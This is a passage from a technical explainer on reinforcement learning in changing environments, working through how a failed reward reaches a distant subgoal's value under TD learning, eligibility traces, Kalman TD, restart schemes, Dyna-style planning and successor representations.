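where S is the number of states and H the number of steps. For the ten-choice task and 50,000 episodes, this gives one probing episode in about 3,200 before the first restart, or around 15 in the whole run. One sample of the distant action would then take 6.6 million episodes on average.

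Random actions are a poor way to reach a distant state when the agent already knows a good route. In the ten-choice task, the agent could follow the known right choices up to some point and only then deviate. Twelve such episodes would sample both actions in every state on the row. With one probing episode in 100, a full round of checks takes 1,200 episodes and nine rounds take 10,800. This requires a known route that still works. It also doesn't help if each of the 1,024 sequences of choices leads to a different place that might start to give reward. There are then 2,048 final actions to check and each probing episode can check only one, so a full round takes the same 204,800 episodes as before.

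DARLING uses a little of this idea in a version for tasks with too many states to list. Gerogiannis and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features of each state and action. Any change then affects at least one of d well-chosen state-action pairs at some step, so the detector only needs to monitor those pairs. When the agent is outside them during a probing episode, the base learner chooses the action, so it isn't picked at random. To find the pairs, DARLING acts at random for a fixed period after each restart. With ten features, two actions, ten steps and 50,000 episodes, their formula for that period gives about 15,300 episodes, nearly a third of the run. In the experiments they picked the pairs by a simpler rule and found that the choice made little difference.

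MASTER's fresh copies have an advantage here because a fresh copy of an optimistic learner gives a high value to whatever it hasn't tried, and so seeks out unexplored states. The regret bound that Wei and Luo quote for one such learner grows as a power of the number of steps, whereas the wait under random actions doubles with every choice. However, a fresh copy starts with no knowledge and earns little reward while it learns. Such copies might be a better probing policy for DARLING than uniform random actions, at least in tasks like the ten-choice one.

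### How DARLING performed

Gerogiannis and colleagues ran DARLING on ten benchmarks, five with a finite list of states and five with linear features. One is a combination lock, where reward depends on a long run of correct choices. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes. In the tests with abrupt changes, they drew the gaps between changes at random, with averages of about 76, 660 or 5,700 episodes. The shortest average gap produced a mean of 659 changes per run, compared with 5 and 20 in two earlier studies they cite. They also tested environments that change gradually.

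DARLING earned the highest total reward in every setting with abrupt changes, on both kinds of task. It beat MASTER throughout. In the drifting tasks with a finite list of states, it also beat the best of the methods that receive information about the changes in advance. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that almost all their experiments violate the assumptions of their theory, which include reachability and a minimum gap between changes, and they present this as a sign of robustness.

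The results are weaker as evidence that the detector works, because total reward doesn't separate the detector's contribution from that of the base learner, which is a strong algorithm called UCB-MQ in the tasks with a finite list of states. If the probing frequency was set by the paper's formula, as reported, then one probing episode in every 76 before the first restart would require a task in which states × actions × steps comes to about 470,000. In much smaller tasks, most of the stretches between changes in the hardest setting would have contained no probing episode, at least until many restarts had raised the frequency. It is hard to see how DARLING could have caught most of those changes promptly, so some of its lead probably comes from something other than prompt detection.

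The DARLING paper also notes that the method can't handle an infinite set of actions, because it would need infinitely many histories, and that so far it applies only to tasks with episodes of fixed length.

### What an alarm contains

When the GLR test detects a change in DARLING's history for opening the chest at step 4, it identifies where the change happened but not which values depend on it. A MASTER alarm is less specific, showing only that the total reward per episode is higher or lower than it should be.

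Both algorithms discard everything the base learner has learned, including values that were still correct, rather than trying to trace the consequences of the change. If a designer keeps the learner and adds only the detector, the alarm itself does not change the key's stored value.

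## How a correction travels from the reward back to the subgoal

An agent that keeps learning will eventually correct the key's value without any alarm, as long as it keeps walking to the chest. The ordinary TD update makes this correction, but moves it back only one state per episode.

### Four episodes after the chest fails

Suppose the agent walks the whole row in every episode and updates each state's value as it leaves that state, with a step size of 0.5. All four stored values are 1 when the chest stops giving a reward.

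| After episode | Chest | Door | Hall | Key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

In episode 1 the agent updates the key, the hall and the door before it finds the chest empty, using the old value of the next state each time, so only the chest's value falls. In episode 2 the door's target is the chest's new value of 0.5, so the door's value falls to 0.75. The hall's value first falls in episode 3 and the key's in episode 4, when the chest's value is down to 0.0625. The key's value reaches 0.5 after episode 7.

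### The rule behind the table

Let V_k(n) be the value of the state at distance k after n episodes, and let V_0 be 0, because nothing follows the chest. Each update mixes a state's own old value with the old value of the next state:

V_k(n) = (1 − α) × V_k(n − 1) + α × V_(k−1)(n − 1)

The solution to this recursion is that V_k(n) equals the probability of getting fewer than k successes in n independent trials, where each trial succeeds with probability α. The recursion's two terms correspond to the two possible outcomes of the last trial. If it fails, which has probability 1 − α, the earlier n − 1 trials must contain fewer than k successes. If it succeeds, they must contain fewer than k − 1. After four episodes, the key's value is the probability that four fair coin tosses don't all come up heads, which is 15/16, or 0.9375.

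With a smaller step size, the wait is much longer. At 0.1, the chest's value falls below half at episode 7, the door's at 17, the hall's at 27 and the key's at 37. Each extra step of distance adds 1/α episodes, or ten here. The key's value first changes in episode 4, by only α⁴, or 0.0001, so for many episodes an engineer looking at it sees almost no sign of a problem.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al., 2018) states that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay of the reward. In the key example, the wait grows only in proportion to the distance because the step size is fixed. It would grow exponentially if the agent weighted all its past targets equally (a step size of 1 divided by the number of visits). After 100 episodes with a full chest, such an agent needs about 100 empty ones to halve the chest's value, 440 for the door's, 1,350 for the hall's and 3,850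 for the key's. Equal weighting is already slow for a bandit arm, and it is nearly 40 times slower for the key, at distance 4.

### Making the correction travel faster

A designer who knows that the chest has changed might raise the step size there. With a step size of 1 at the chest and 0.1 elsewhere, the chest's value is correct after one episode, but the key's value still takes 28 episodes to fall below half. Most of the delay comes from the door, the hall and the key.

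Raising the step size to 1 everywhere corrects the key's value in episode 4, as soon as the change has had enough episodes to pass along the row. But each stored value is then the latest target, with no averaging, so noisy rewards along the way make the key's value noisy too.

Another option is to use more of the future rewards in each update. A two-step return adds the next two rewards to the stored value of the state after them. The key's target becomes 0 + 0 + V(door), and the door's target is the last two rewards of the episode, with no stored value. The correction now reaches the key in two jumps instead of four, so the key falls below half at episode 17, the same episode at which the door does under one-step updates. Three-step returns don't speed this up for the key, because the first jump reaches only the hall, next to the door, and the key still needs a second.

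Monte Carlo learning extends the update as far as possible, to the end of the episode. The target for each state is the total reward the agent actually received from there on. The empty chest therefore directly affects the update to every state's value, and the key's value falls below half at episode 7, together with the chest's. The agent can't update anything until the episode ends.

Eligibility traces give a range of settings between these extremes. Each state has a trace, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and that the agent multiplies by λ, a factor between 0 and 1, at every later step. (This is the undiscounted case.) The agent applies each TD error to all states in proportion to their traces:

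V(s) ← V(s) + α × (TD error) × trace(s)

With λ = 0.9, the traces when the agent opens the chest are 1 for the chest, 0.9 for the door, 0.81 for the hall and 0.729 for the key. With a step size of 0.1, the TD error of −1 lowers the key's value to about 0.927 in the first episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that λ = 0 gives the one-step update and λ = 1 gives whole-episode learning.

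An agent can also save the episode and make its one-step updates afterwards in reverse order, starting at the chest. The door's update then uses the chest's new value, the hall's uses the door's, and so on, so the key's value changes in the first episode. With a step size of 1, the whole row is correct after one episode. With a step size of 0.1, the key's value falls below half at episode 34 instead of 37. Reversing the order removes the three episodes the correction needs to reach the key, but at this step size each update still closes only a tenth of the gap.

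The table compares these methods. Its last column shows the effect of noise as the standard deviation of the key's stored value over a long period without change, assuming that each of the three steps before the chest gives a reward of +1 or −1 at random.

| Method (step size 0.1 unless stated) | Episode at which the key falls below half | Standard deviation of the key's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
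| One-step updates | 37 | 0.31 |
| One-step updates in reverse order | 34 | 0.31 |
| Step size 1 at the chest only | 28 | 0.31 |
| Traces, λ = 0.5 | 21 | 0.33 |
| Two-step returns | 17 | 0.36 |
| Traces, λ = 0.9 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Whole-episode reward | 7 | 0.40 |
| Step size 1 everywhere | 4 | 1.73 |

For whole-episode learning, the target has a variance of 3. With a constant step size α, the variance of the value estimate is α/(2 − α) times that, or 0.158, so its standard deviation is 0.40.

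Looking further ahead has only a small drawback here. Whole-episode learning with a step size of 0.05 even has a lower standard deviation (0.28) and a shorter wait (14 episodes) than one-step learning at 0.1. One-step updates are more useful when many routes pass through the same states. If ten different keys open the same door, the door's stored value averages the results of all ten routes, whereas whole-episode learning estimates each key's value only from the episodes that used it. The economics survey reports that Sutton, who introduced TD learning in 1988, found that it learned faster than Monte Carlo on a random walk over five states, where many routes cross. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that a Monte Carlo estimate has to average over all possible futures, which is harder when the reward is delayed.

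Another drawback of longer returns, and of a detector on the total reward, is that they depend on what the agent did next. If the agent sometimes wanders off in the hall, the key's estimated value is right for an agent that wanders but too low for one that doesn't.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead train a neural network on finished episodes to predict the total reward, then reward the agent at each step by how much that step changed the prediction. In the ideal case, the expected future reward is zero at every step, so learning a value only requires averaging immediate rewards. In the key example, picking up the key would give a reward of 1 immediately and opening the chest would give 0. The key would then resemble a bandit arm, and a detector on its redistributed reward could find the change. But a learned predictor produces the redistributed reward, so the outdated estimate would be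 in the predictor instead of the value table, and the agent would presumably keep getting credit for the key until the network had trained on enough empty chests.

### A detector at every state

A designer might instead put a change detector on each state's targets. The agent keeps each state's stored value fixed until that state's detector signals a change, then replaces it with the average of the targets since the change.

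After 100 episodes with a full chest, the GLR test raises an alarm in the third episode with an empty one, and the agent sets the chest's value to 0. Until then every target at the door has been 1, so the door's detector has no evidence of a change. Counting from the first empty chest, it gets its first target of 0 in episode 4 and raises its alarm in episode 6. The hall's alarm follows in episode 9 and the key's in episode 12. Each detector can start collecting evidence only after the one before it has raised its alarm, so the delays add up.

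Twelve episodes is still much better than 37, because the example has no noise and three zeros are convincing. If the three steps before the chest have the coin-toss rewards, the earlier rough estimate of 36 episodes per noisy step gives 3 + 36 + 36 + 36 = 111 episodes after a history of 1,000, compared with 116 for a single detector on the key's total reward. The two are close because the delay of the test is roughly proportional to the variance, and the variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the steps. With noisy rewards, splitting the problem among the states therefore makes each test easier but doesn't make the whole correction much quicker.

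If the agent also runs ordinary TD updates between alarms, the change can become even harder to detect at the door and the hall. The chest's value then falls gradually, so the door's targets also fall gradually instead of dropping all at once, and the hall's targets fall more gradually still. The GLR test compares one constant average with two, so it is less suited to a gradual decline than to a sudden drop.

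### The agent has to keep walking

All of these methods, from one-step updates to a detector at every state, depend on new visits. Stopping the agent halfway can show this.

Suppose the step size is again 0.5 and, from episode 3 onwards, a time limit ends every episode as the agent arrives at the door. The agent takes no further steps from the door, so the door's value stays at 0.75 and the chest's at 0.25. The hall's value keeps moving towards the door's, and the key's towards the hall's, until both are 0.75. Every TD error that the agent still observes is then 0, so further visits to the key won't lower its value. A whole-episode learner that counted the return of these unfinished episodes as 0 would bring the key's value down to 0, but it would do the same if the chest were still full.

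The result is less harmful when the agent leaves because it has found something better. Suppose the agent stores a value for each action, and a side room next to the door gives a reward of 0.6. After episode 3 the stored value of unlocking the door is 0.5, so the agent turns into the side room from then on. If it updates each state towards the best action available in the next one, the values of the key and the hall correctly move towards 0.6, the reward they now lead to. Unlocking the door keeps its value of 0.5 and the chest keeps 0.125, although both should be 0. These errors have no effect until the side room's value drops below 0.5, when the agent goes back to the empty chest.

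Wan and colleagues tested a harder case with Sarsa(λ), a TD method that learns the values of the actions the agent actually takes. They set λ to 0.95, so a correction could travel a long way back along the path of the current episode, but not to states outside that path. In their environment with two end points, training after the reward change stayed close to the end point whose reward had dropped, so the traces covered only states in that area. Everywhere else, the agent still headed for the same end point as before.

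The agent must also still be learning. Wan and colleagues point out that some methods reduce their step size or exploration over time, which can prevent them from adapting to any change, however often they visit the affected states. An agent whose designers have switched off its updates is the extreme case.

The agent needs a stored link between the key and the chest to correct the key's value without another walk. A model of the task provides this link, and so do successor representations, which record how often each state leads to each of the others. Kalman-filter TD learning instead stores the link as a record of how the stored values vary together.

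### Letting a surprise at the chest move the key

The Kalman filter is a method from engineering for tracking a quantity through noisy, indirect measurements, such as the position of an aircraft through radar echoes. Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Kalman Temporal Differences*, apply it to values. They treat the values as the hidden quantity and each reward as a measurement of the difference between two of them:

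r = V(s) − V(next) + noise

At the chest there is no next state, so its reward measures V(chest) directly. The filter stores an estimate of every value and also a covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each estimate and the covariance of each pair. After a reward, the agent changes the value of every state s at once:

change in V(s) = (covariance of V(s) with the predicted reward) ÷ (variance of the predicted reward + variance of the noise) × surprise

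The surprise is the ordinary TD error. Each state has its own gain, which multiplies this error in place of the step size.

In the key example, the agent has seen many rewards of 0 between the key and the hall, the hall and the door, and the door and the chest, which ties the four values together. Once the starting assumptions no longer matter, an error in the chest's value implies an equal error in the key's. The covariance of the two values therefore equals the variance of the chest's value, and the gains are equal. If the gain at the chest is 0.1, the first empty chest lowers all four values to 0.9 and the second lowers them to 0.81. The key's value falls below 0.5 at episode 7, as it does under whole-episode learning.

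The filter has an advantage over traces because its link between the key and the chest lasts from one episode to the next. If every new episode started at the chest, traces would leave the key's value unchanged, but the filter would still lower it along with the chest's.

This works only if the gain stays high. Geist and Pietquin note that the variance of an estimate shrinks as data accumulate, roughly like a count of visits. In the basic filter, a surprising reward doesn't increase the variance again, so after 100 episodes the gain at the chest would be about 1/101 and the filter would be as slow as a plain average. They therefore model the true values as drifting in a random walk, which adds some uncertainty at every step. They say that how much to add is an open question. In their experiments, they increase the whole covariance matrix by a small fixed proportion each time, which gives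 recent data more weight.

The form of this drift matters a great deal for distant subgoals. Increasing the whole matrix in proportion keeps the key tied to the chest. If each value instead drifts independently, which sounds more natural, every new visit to the chest weakens the tie. Suppose the gain at the chest settles at 0.1, the key starts out fully tied to the chest, and the agent visits only the chest. The key's gain and the surprise then each shrink by a tenth at every visit. The key's value falls by 0.1 + 0.081 + 0.0656 and so on, a total of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. It stops at 0.47, while the chest's value continues to 0.

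The covariance matrix also needs a lot of memory and computation, and Geist and Pietquin report that both grow with the square of the number of parameters. Four values need 16 entries, and a million values need a trillion. Their basic method assumes that each action always leads to the same next state, because random transitions bias its estimates. A second version removes the bias, and they show that under some strong assumptions it fits values to whole-episode returns. Like other methods that use long returns, it can't learn about one policy from the behaviour of another without further corrections. *Kalman meets Bellman* (2020) extends the approach to deep neural networks.

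*Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić, 2026), the most recent work on the method, extends the filter to nonlinear problems and to uncertainty that doesn't follow a bell curve. For changing environments, it lets the parameters that determine the values drift and includes uncertainty about the next state's future value in the gain. The paper describes including this uncertainty as "critical in non-stationary environments".

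The experiments by Arnaoutis and colleagues don't test that claim. In the first, the filter learns the values of a system with a mass, a spring and a damper whose physical properties stay constant. They used the version of the filter that leaves out drift, and it reached a lower error in fewer episodes than TD learning with a fixed step size of 0.1. In the second, a program chooses which of ten segments of a wall to heat, in order to reduce heat flow through a fluid. They model this task as stationary too, and each episode is a single step, so it has no subgoals. The filter and ordinary TD learning reached the same minimum.

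One of their results suggests why the drift term would be needed. In a test on the spring system, the agent explored less as training went on, so the policy whose values it was learning kept changing. The filter treated those values as fixed, and its range of likely values sometimes excluded the correct one. In the heating task, adding a little drift to stop the variance from falling to zero made the estimate less exact, as one would expect when nothing is changing. Neither result shows how quickly the filter would lower the value of a distant subgoal after a reward disappears.

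## What to do after an alarm: erase values, reset some, or recompute them

After a detector raises an alarm at the chest, the designer can have the program erase everything the agent has learned, adjust some of the values, or recompute the values from a record of how the states connect. The choice determines whether the key ends up with a correct value, a blank one or the old one.

### Erasing everything

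*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm that erases values on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. It divides the run into epochs of equal length. At the start of each epoch, it clears every visit count and sets every stored value to the highest total reward that the remaining steps in the episode could give. A step can give at most 1, so the key gets a value of 4, the hall 3, the door 2 and the chest 1. If the chest has failed, the key's value is too high by 1 before the restart and by 4 after it.

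The values are deliberately set too high. The agent always takes the action with the highest stored value, so it keeps trying an overvalued action until the results bring the value down. An agent with settled habits never picks up the lamp, but after a restart the lamp's value is as high as the key's, so the agent goes back to the cellar and finds out whether the second chest now gives a reward. Resetting every value to 0 would also remove the stale values, but the agent would then have no reason to explore.

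Between restarts, the agent updates each value only at the end of a stage. With four steps per episode, the first stage lasts 4 visits and the next ones 5, 6 and 7, and later stages keep growing by about a quarter. At the end of a stage the agent averages the targets from that stage alone, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and keeps the result only if it is lower than the old value. Without the bonus, the values after a restart with an empty chest are:

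| After episode | Key | Hall | Door | Chest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (restart) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction still moves back one state at a time, now one per stage. But the restart erases every old value, so the agent can't relearn the outdated value of 1 from the hall, which it does when the designer resets only the key's value.

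Without a restart, the agent would eventually notice an empty chest, but slowly, because stages become very long as visits accumulate. If the chest fails just after episode 957 of an epoch, at the end of a stage, the chest's value reaches 0 after episode 1,192, the door's after 1,485, the hall's after 1,851 and the key's after 2,308. A restart would cut the remaining wait to 22 episodes. The restart matters even more when the reward improves, because values cannot rise within an epoch.

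The number of epochs that gives the best guarantee is

D = (Δ²T / (SAH²))^(1/3)

where T is now the total number of steps, and S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, as before. Δ is the variation budget, which adds up the largest change in rewards and transitions at every step from each episode to the next. For the key example with 10,000 episodes and one failure of the chest, Δ is 1 and T is 40,000. D is then about 8.5, or a restart every 1,170 episodes. The agent erases everything about eight times because of one change, and after the chest fails it may wait more than a thousand episodes for the next restart.

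The designer also has to know Δ in advance. Mao and colleagues remove this requirement with a second algorithm, which uses a bandit to choose the number of epochs. It splits the run into phases, tries one candidate number in each, and uses the reward earned in that phase as the candidate's reward. In the key example it would have 25 phases to compare seven candidates, so it couldn't learn much about any of them.

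DARLING and MASTER erase after an alarm instead of on a schedule, but they erase just as much. DARLING even clears its detection histories, so if another change soon follows, the detector has little old data to compare it with.

The loss of valid knowledge is easiest to see with more keys. Suppose the first room has ten keys, each leading down its own hall to its own chest, and the agent has learned that nine of the chests are empty. A restart sets the value of all ten keys to 4. The agent must then take each of the nine useless keys 15 times before its value falls to 1, which is what the good key is worth. It therefore needs at least 135 episodes to relearn that the nine chests are empty, which hadn't changed.

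### Resetting only part of what the agent has learned

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes partial, adaptive and selective restarts to avoid both complete forgetting and a fixed restart schedule.

A partial restart raises each value by the most that it could have changed, instead of raising it to the theoretical maximum. Nonaka and colleagues prove that the best achievable value of any action can't move by more than

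Δ_r + ½ × Δ_p × (highest value at any later step)

where Δ_r is the budget for rewards and Δ_p the budget for transitions. The half comes from the way Δ_p counts changes. If the door jams, the probability of reaching the chest falls from 1 to 0 and the probability of staying put rises from 0 to 1, so Δ_p is 2 although only one event has changed. The bound is then ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which is exactly what the key loses. The corresponding bound by Mao and colleagues is HΔ_p, or 8, which is useless because no value in the example can exceed 4.

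With ten keys, a partial restart can save many episodes. If the designer knows that the change is at most 0.5, the restart raises the values of the nine useless keys from 0 to 0.5. The good key is still worth 1, so the agent wastes no episodes on the others.

A partial restart does much less for a stale value. Suppose the budget is 1 and the chest has failed. The restart raises the key's value from 1 to 2, because the agent has no evidence at the key of whether the reward rose or fell. The 0 from the chest then has to travel back through four stages and reaches the key after episode 22, as it does with a full restart.

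Adaptive restarts change only the timing. The agent monitors its total reward over a sliding window of W episodes, where W is roughly the number of episodes it needed to learn the task. It records the total for the first window, when it was still learning (r_L), for the best window so far (r_B) and for the latest window (r_C). If n windows remain in the run, it restarts when r_C × n < r_L + r_B × (n − 1). This is the same as

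r_B − r_C > (r_B − r_L) / n

The left side is the reward the agent now loses in each window. The right side is the reward it would lose by learning everything again, spread over the remaining windows. Suppose a window is 50 episodes, the agent earned 25 in its first window and 50 in its best, and 20 windows remain. The right side is then 1.25, so the agent restarts after the second empty chest. With only one window left, it would restart only if the loss exceeded 25.

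This is a sensible way to decide whether relearning is worthwhile, but it compares the latest window with the luckiest one. If the chest normally gives a reward in nine episodes out of ten, an average window earns 45 and the best might earn 49. The threshold is then a loss of 1.2, so an average window would trigger a restart even though nothing has changed. Nonaka and colleagues report that the rule restarted only after real changes in one of their test environments, so this may be less of a problem in practice than the formula suggests. They acknowledge that the rule can't detect a change that doesn't affect the agent's reward, as with the lamp.

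Selective restarts come closest to correcting the key directly. Each time the agent takes an action, it compares the new target, the reward plus the next state's value, with the target from its previous visit. If the difference is at least as large as the bound above, it goes back over the recorded steps that led to this state and adjusts the value of each one. The size of the adjustment is

γ × (bound) / (H − h)

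for an action at step h, where γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for actions with higher values. It is 1 when a state has only one action. The adjustment is downward if the new target is lower and upward if it is higher.

In the key example with a budget of 1, the first empty chest lowers the target there from 1 to 0, which is just enough. The door's value falls by 1 to 0, the hall's by ½ to 0.5, and the key's by ⅓ to about 0.67. Ordinary TD updates start much more slowly. But the key's value is still wrong, and the second empty chest gives the same target as the first, so it causes no further adjustment there. Ordinary learning has to correct the remaining error.

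The size of the adjustment also depends on the designer's budget for total change, not on the size of the surprise. With a budget of 2, the same empty chest would have had no effect. The paper's main text reverses the trigger, making an adjustment when the bound is larger than the difference. The description here follows the pseudocode, which is the only version that makes sense as a response to surprise.

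### How the partial methods performed

Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods in two kinds of environment. The first is a randomly generated task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, whose rewards and transitions shift towards new random targets over 10,000 episodes. In the second, the agent enters one of two combination locks and must then choose the right action at every step. The final reward is 1 in one lock and 0.25 in the other, and all earlier rewards are 0. In the version with abrupt changes, the two final rewards swap every 1,001 episodes. This resembles the key example, except that whenever one chest gets worse, the other gets better.

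| Method | Environment | Fall in dynamic regret against RestartQ-UCB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive and partial restarts | Random task | 74% |
| Adaptive and partial restarts | Locks, abrupt swaps | 45% |
| Selective restarts with a different base learner | Locks, abrupt swaps | 91% |

The 74% comparison is fair because both sides use the same base learner. Nonaka and colleagues attribute much of the difference to RestartQ-UCB restarting very often, usually when its policy was still good. They also tuned the baseline, and the best setting removed its uncertainty bonus, even though the theory depends on that bonus. At the settings the theory requires, the bonus is so large that, with an accepted failure chance of 1%, the chest's value in the key example wouldn't start to fall until visit 769.

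The 91% is harder to interpret. The selective method runs on RandomizedQ, a newer learner that updates its values at every step. Nonaka and colleagues don't report how RandomizedQ does without selective restarts, so some of the gain probably comes from the learner. The advantage also fades, because the selective method begins to lose reward after some thousands of episodes. Nonaka and colleagues describe the adjustment formula as heuristic, and each result comes from only five runs. The locks are also only five steps long, so the tests provide little evidence about subgoals dozens of steps from their reward.

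Partial restarts require the variation budget, which designers rarely know. Nonaka and colleagues note that overestimating it to be cautious makes a partial restart behave much like a full one.

### Recomputing from a model

The selective method keeps its record of which steps led where only until the current learning stage ends. An agent that keeps this record permanently has a model of the task, and can use it to correct the key's value without guessing how much to change it.

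Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced a family of designs called Dyna. A Dyna agent learns a model from experience and also stores values. Between real steps, it picks a state from the model, looks up the reward and next state recorded there, and updates its values as it would after a real step. According to the short introduction *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, the agent does no planning between observing a state and acting. It acts on stored values, which the simulated steps update in the background.

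Suppose the chest's value has already fallen to 0 and the simulated updates use a step size of 1. The agent must then update the door, the hall and the key in that order. If it picks one of the four states at random for each simulated step, it needs 12 steps on average. In a house with 1,000 states it needs 3,000 steps, nearly all of them on states that the chest doesn't affect.

Prioritised sweeping removes this waste. The agent records each state's predecessors, which are the states from which an action can lead to it. When a value changes, the agent puts the predecessors in a queue, ranked by how much the change could affect them, and updates the first one. A change at the chest puts the door in the queue, the door's change adds the hall, and the hall's change adds the key. The key's value is correct after three updates, however large the house is. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function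 Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (2012) credits the idea to Peng and Williams and to Moore and Atkeson, who all published it in 1993. In a test cited in an older survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, prioritised sweeping found the best policy with about half the experience and a third of the computation that Dyna needed. It needed about 20 times less experience than a learner without a model, but twice the computation.

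Replaying a saved episode backwards has a similar effect but reaches fewer states, as *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013) points out. Reverse replay corrects only the states the agent visited in that episode, whereas prioritised sweeping uses a model to correct every state that leads to the change. If ten keys open the same door, replay corrects the value of the key the agent took, while prioritised sweeping corrects the values of all ten.

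Dyna's random updates need only a model that predicts what follows a state. Sweeping back from the chest requires a model that gives the states that lead to a given state, which *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) calls a predecessor model. The agent can store both in a task with few states, but if the models are neural networks, the backward one has to be trained as well.

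Recomputed values are only as accurate as the reward recorded in the model. If the model averages all the rewards the chest has ever given, then after 100 full chests and one empty one, even a perfect sweep sets the key's value to 0.99. When the GLR change detector raises its alarm at the third empty chest, the program can delete the 100 old rewards from that one entry, leaving an average of 0. A sweep then corrects the values of the door, the hall and the key before the next episode.

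The usual objection to models is memory. A full table of transitions has an entry for each combination of state, action and next state, so 1,000 states and ten actions need 10 million entries. *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) points out that if most transitions never occur and the agent doesn't store them, the table shrinks to about the size of an ordinary value table, 10,000 entries here. Mao and colleagues give two other reasons to avoid models. A model estimated in a changing environment can wrongly indicate that some transitions almost never happen, and an agent that shares its environment with other agents may not see their actions, which prevents it from estimating transitions properly.

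### Storing future visits

The successor representation stores less than a model but more than a value. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed it as a way to treat states as similar when they lead to similar futures. For each pair of states, the agent stores M(s, x), the number of times it can expect to visit x when it starts from s and follows its present policy. Its stored rewards R(x) are separate, and the value of a state is

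V(s) = sum over all x of M(s, x) × R(x)

Counting the starting state as a visit, the table for the key example is:

| Starting from | Key | Hall | Door | Chest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the change, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the key's value is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. After the change, the agent replaces one stored reward, and the sums for the key, the hall, the door and the chest all become 0. This takes no sweep, whatever the distance to the chest. If the agent instead updates the chest's reward gradually with a step size of 0.1, the values of the key and the chest both fall below half their original level at episode 7. If a detector triggers the replacement, both values are correct at the third empty chest.

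*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains why the successor representation lies between the two older approaches. Getting a value from it takes about as little computation as looking up a stored one, yet a local change in reward reaches every value immediately, as it would with a model. However, the agent has to learn M before the reward changes. It does this by TD updates like those for values, so the information that the key leads to the chest also travels back one state per episode.

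M has an entry for every pair of states, like the covariance matrix in Kalman-filter learning. For larger tasks, Carvalho and colleagues describe successor features, which predict how much of each of a few shared features the agent will meet, instead of how often it will visit each state. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so that a change in reward is a change in the weights. The features also have to separate the things that can change. If a single feature stands for "an open chest", lowering its weight after the first chest fails will also lower the value of the lamp.

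### When the stored visits are out of date

Suppose the door jams and the chest stays full. The chest's stored reward of 1 remains correct, but M still predicts one future visit to the chest after the agent picks up the key, so the sum gives the key a value of 1 instead of 0. M is also cached, and the jammed door has made it out of date.

The agent can relearn M by walking to the door, but the correction again spreads slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for key and chest takes 27 episodes to fall below half. An agent with a model only has to learn the new transition at the door and run a short sweep.

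*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes a test of this difference in people, by Momennejad and colleagues. Participants learned which sequences of states led to which amounts of money. Then either the amounts at the end changed or the links leading to them did. Participants adjusted better to changed amounts, as the successor representation predicts, but they also adjusted partly to changed links, which it does not predict. The paper reproduces this partial adjustment by applying the Kalman filter to the entries of M, so that a surprise about one entry also changes related ones. That might help an agent with a jammed door, though, as with the filter in general, it is hard to decide how fast things drift.

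M can also lead an agent to a worse choice when only a reward has changed, because it describes the present policy. Suppose the side room next to the door gives a reward of 0.6 and a bench beside the key gives 0.3. While the chest was full, the agent always unlocked the door, so M contains no visits to the side room. When the chest fails, the key's value becomes 0. That is correct if the agent goes on unlocking the door, but it could enter the side room instead. Because 0.3 is more than 0, the agent sits on the bench and misses the 0.6. A backward sweep avoids this because it uses the value of the best action at each state. It sets the door's value to 0.6, then the hall's, then the key's.

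Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the new values are usually a good first guess. A partial remedy they describe is generalised policy improvement. The agent stores a separate set of visits for each of several policies, uses the new rewards to calculate each action's value under every policy, and takes the action with the highest value. The key gets its correct value of 0.6 if one of the stored policies goes to the side room, but otherwise the method doesn't help.

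The agent may also have to find the reward's new location, which it cannot calculate from old visits. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) reports tests in which the reward moved. Agents that used successor representations changed their behaviour within a few episodes, while agents with ordinary cached values kept returning to the old location, which made them less likely to find the new one. Agents that used the paper's own version of successor representations, which commits to an action for several steps at a time, adapted even better, probably because they explored more coherently just after the move.

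### How hard it is to keep the best value current

Three updates were enough for the key, but a local change can affect far more than one row. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, ask how much computation an algorithm needs in the worst case to handle such a change. They change one action in one state of a task the algorithm has already solved, moving some probability from one next state to another. The algorithm must then give a new estimate of the best achievable value from the starting state. It doesn't have to list the new best actions, because a single change can alter them in almost every state.

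They prove that the time per change, averaged over a long series of changes, must grow almost in proportion to S × A × H, which is 100,000 for a task with 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps. Roughly, this means that in some tasks no algorithm can handle small changes much faster than by recomputing everything. This holds even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best value ever reaches H/4 or always stays below H/100.

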